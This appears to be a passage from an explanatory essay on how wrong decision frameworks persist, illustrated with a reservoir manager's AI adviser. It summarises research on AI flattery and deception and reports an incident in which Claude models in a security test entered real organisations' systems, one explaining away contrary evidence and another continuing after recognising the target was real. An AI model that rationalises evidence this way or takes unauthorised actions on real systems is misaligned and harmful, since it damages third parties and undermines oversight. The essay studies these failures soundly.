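The overconfident artist blames disappointing sales on weak demand and stops making an effort. At zero effort, his framework predicts his sales perfectly, so a rival framework with the correct level of talent can't predict them any better. The underconfident artist keeps moving between two levels of effort, and his framework can't explain the sales at both with a single level of demand. He will eventually switch to a correct framework, however high his threshold for switching.

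In *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts*, Ba (2021) proves that this difference is general. A wrong framework can survive every rival, for at least some starting beliefs, only if it can lead to behaviour under which its predictions match the observed outcomes exactly. Economists call such a match a *self-confirming equilibrium*. The framework may still be badly wrong about actions that nobody takes. Ba gives the example of an investor who is very pessimistic about shares, stays out of the market and never finds out how his own trades would have done.

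If a framework lacks such an equilibrium, even a slightly better rival will displace it. Suppose the river gauge works, and a rival framework gives the river a 20% chance of rising in a warm dry week, while the adviser gives it 10%. The true chance is 80%, but after about six such weeks the evidence would typically favor the rival by more than 20 to 1. The manager can therefore discover that the adviser is wrong without a complete theory of snowmelt.

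Even if a framework fits well in the long run, bad luck early on may cause a switch before the decision-maker reaches the equilibrium. Under some technical conditions, Ba finds that a framework is safe from this only if its starting beliefs give enough weight to the versions that support such equilibria. The required weight is one divided by the threshold, or 5% for a threshold of 20. A safe framework has some chance of lasting against any rival, but it isn't certain to last.

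This is why a simple wrong framework with firm starting beliefs can outlast a complex correct one. Suppose a correct framework has 40 equally weighted versions, only one of which is true. A simple false framework has a single version, which predicts the observed outcomes as well as the true one because of how people are behaving. After enough data, the other 39 versions contribute almost nothing to the correct framework's likelihood. Averaged over the starting weights, that likelihood is then a fortieth of the false framework's, so a decision-maker with a likelihood-ratio threshold of 20 drops the correct framework.

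The same thing can happen when a framework is correct but its user starts out too confident in the wrong possibility. Ba (2025), in *Online Appendix for “Robust Misspecified Models”*, proves this for a reader of political news. Suppose the truth is moderate, so half of all news favours the left, and a left-leaning newspaper slants 40% of the rest to the left. Then 70% of its stories lean left. A reader may know about the slant and accept that the truth could be moderate, but start out almost certain that it lies on the left, where 90% of news would favour the left. She then expects 94% of the stories to lean left. A cruder framework that has no moderate option and misjudges the slant can predict exactly 70%, and will probably replace hers.

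### Applying the theory to AI systems

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, February 2026) uses this theory to explain why AI systems flatter users, invent facts or deceive even after being trained not to. It treats the AI as a learner that makes good choices by the standards of a wrong framework. For instance, a model that can't distinguish a user's approval from accuracy may learn that agreeing with people is the way to be right.

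Xu and colleagues take their two general theorems from Esponda and Pouzo. The first describes how to find every behaviour that could last. One starts with all possible actions, deletes those that no belief learned from the remaining actions would justify, and repeats this until nothing more can be deleted. Under the second, a learner eventually takes only the actions that are left, even if it never settles on one of them. Xu and colleagues conclude that a system is guaranteed to be safe only if all of these actions are safe.

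The method is easy to apply to the reservoir, where the manager can only make room or keep the reservoir full. A rain-only adviser learns a chance of at most 30%, whatever mix of the two actions the manager tries, so the method immediately deletes making room. The table also shows what happens if the adviser's framework includes temperature, or if someone measures the spill.

| Adviser's framework | Spill measured? | Chance learned for warm dry weeks | Surviving advice |
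|---|---|---|---|
| Rain only | No | 7% to 30% | Keep full |
| Rain only | Yes | 30% | Keep full |
| Rain and temperature | No | 0% to 80% | Either |
| Rain and temperature | Yes | 80% | Make room |

Better records of the spill don't help the rain-only adviser, because its framework can't account for what they show. Adding temperature to the framework without measuring the spill makes the right advice possible, but an adviser that starts by keeping the reservoir full may never discover it. Only making both changes guarantees the right advice. Xu and colleagues emphasise changing the AI's framework over changing its rewards, but at the reservoir the records need to change too.

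In their own simplified theoretical models of each failure, flattery either becomes permanent or alternates with better behaviour, depending on the rewards, and deception can persist even when the real risks are high. They also tested six language models, including GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, to map which conditions led to safe behaviour. They report that it occurred only within narrow ranges of rewards, as their theory predicted.

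The experiments are weaker evidence than the theorems might suggest. The theorems hold for any learner that meets their assumptions, which include revising its beliefs towards the best fit and acting almost optimally on them. If a language model behaves similarly, that doesn't show it works this way, since other mechanisms could produce the same behaviour. A deployed model also doesn't usually retrain itself between decisions, so the reservoir's loop occurs only if somebody feeds the incomplete records back, by retraining the adviser on them or including them in its instructions.

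### When a model explains away the evidence

A wrong framework can also persist within a single task if the system interprets each new fact to fit it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes this happening in security tests of its Claude models. The instructions said the models were in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that supplied the test environment, the models did have access, and three of them entered the real systems of three organisations. These models differed in how they reasoned about what they found.

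Early on, Claude Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, and noted that what it was planning would be unacceptable there. It then decided that it was still in a simulation, partly because it didn't recognise the genuine authorities that vouched for the security of its connections. It also took the systems' 2026 date as proof that somebody had staged them. It never reconsidered, and when outside systems responded to its actions, it took them for scripted parts of the exercise.

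The date was no evidence of staging. The tests took place in 2026, so real systems would have shown that year, and a realistic simulation probably would have too. A model could have noticed this by checking what date it would see in a real deployment.

In all four of its runs, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the system was real but didn't stop. In two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. An internal research model also began by treating everything as simulated. Later it noticed that the system it had entered belonged to an account unconnected to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped without being told to.

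Anthropic cautions that these were isolated incidents, not a controlled comparison. The most recent model behaved best, which is consistent with more advanced models responding better, but Anthropic says it would need more tests to be confident of this. It also says that even this model went further than it should have. Anthropic found no sign that the models were pursuing their own goals, and considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models' belief was arguably reasonable at first, given their instructions. About a month later, Anthropic was still planning an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

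The incidents show that a model can keep an assumption from its instructions despite contrary evidence. They don't test the theory of misspecified learning, and the models were acting for themselves rather than advising a person. Still, an adviser told that it is working in "a typical river basin" could explain away snow in the same way, so the manager should check the assumptions in the adviser's instructions.

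### Signs of a wrong framework

One sign of a wrong framework is that the exceptions all point the same way. Counting bad misses can mislead, because an adviser that always gives a 10% chance of a rise in inflow can be badly wrong only when the inflow rises, even if its forecasts are sound. The manager should instead keep a running total of outcomes minus forecasts. At a forecast of 10%, each rise adds 0.9 and each week without one subtracts 0.1. If the forecasts are sound, the total after ten independent weeks should usually be within about 2 of zero, but with eight rises it is 7.

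As with the Brier scores, she should keep separate totals for each kind of week, because forecasting too few rises in spring and too many in autumn would cancel out in a single total.

A second sign is a growing list of explanations added after the fact. The adviser might attribute the first unexpected rise to a faulty gauge, the second to a release from an upstream dam, and the third to a farmer's sluice. Any of these may be true, but each should lead to a prediction that could turn out false, such as that the upstream operator's log shows a release that day. If nobody checks these predictions, the adviser can explain every failure without changing its forecasts.

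Neither sign appears if the errors never reach the records, so the manager should ask what her records would look like if the advice were wrong. At the reservoir without a river gauge, the records show "no rise" for warm dry weeks whether or not the snow melts, so a clean record isn't evidence that the advice is right. People downstream may have better evidence. If the river in the town is higher than her releases can explain, water is coming from a source her records don't show.

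### What to do about it, and what it costs

The manager can keep applying a rival framework alongside the adviser's, decide beforehand how much evidence would make her switch to it, and sometimes depart from the advice to see what happens.

| Remedy | What it makes possible | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Score a rival in parallel | Shows whether another account predicts better | Someone has to build it and keep it up to date |
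| Fix a switching threshold beforehand | Stops her from moving the goalposts | A low one discards sound advice, a high one prolongs bad advice |
| Depart from the advice occasionally | Produces outcomes that the advice would hide | Some departures waste water |

The rival framework's forecasts should be recorded before the outcomes are known. Ba's appendix shows that if the manager instead judges each framework by whichever of its versions fits best in hindsight, a flexible enough rival will eventually displace any framework, including the true one. Some version of the rival will always fit the chance patterns in the data.

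Adding rivals makes it more likely that one of them is right, but also that a wrong one wins by luck. If the adviser's probabilities are correct, the chance that a given rival ever reaches 20 to 1 against the adviser's framework is at most 5%, by the same inequality that let the manager check her bets every week. With five rivals, the chance that at least one reaches that threshold could be as high as 25%. Raising the threshold to 100 to 1 brings the limit back to 5%. Ba finds that even the true framework may lose when the number of rivals is unlimited, but that the earlier results still hold if the number is limited and the threshold is high enough for that number.

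For a fault as large as the missing snow, the higher threshold would make the manager wait only one extra week. With a working gauge, two rises in two warm dry weeks favour the snow-fed framework by 64 to 1, and a third brings this to 512 to 1. Reaching either threshold takes much longer when the fault is smaller or when the weeks all come from the same spring.

Without a gauge on the river or the spillway, she can learn about the melt only by departing from the advice. Before spring begins, she could randomly pick two of the expected ten warm, dry weeks and plan to make room in the reservoir during them. Choosing in advance matters because people seldom admit that they don't know something when they have AI advice in front of them. If the adviser is right, she loses some water in those two weeks. She should depart from the advice only to make room, because filling the reservoir when the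 adviser recommends making room could flood the town.

She should then score the snow-fed rival only on the weeks when a rise could have shown. The chance of a rise in both weeks is 0.8², or 64%, and two rises would be enough to push the odds past 20 to 1. If she just gave the new records to the rain-only adviser, it would raise its forecast for dry weeks from 7% to about 12% and still recommend keeping the reservoir full.

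A gauge on the spillway would be a one-time expense, but it would let her count all ten weeks without releasing water as an experiment.
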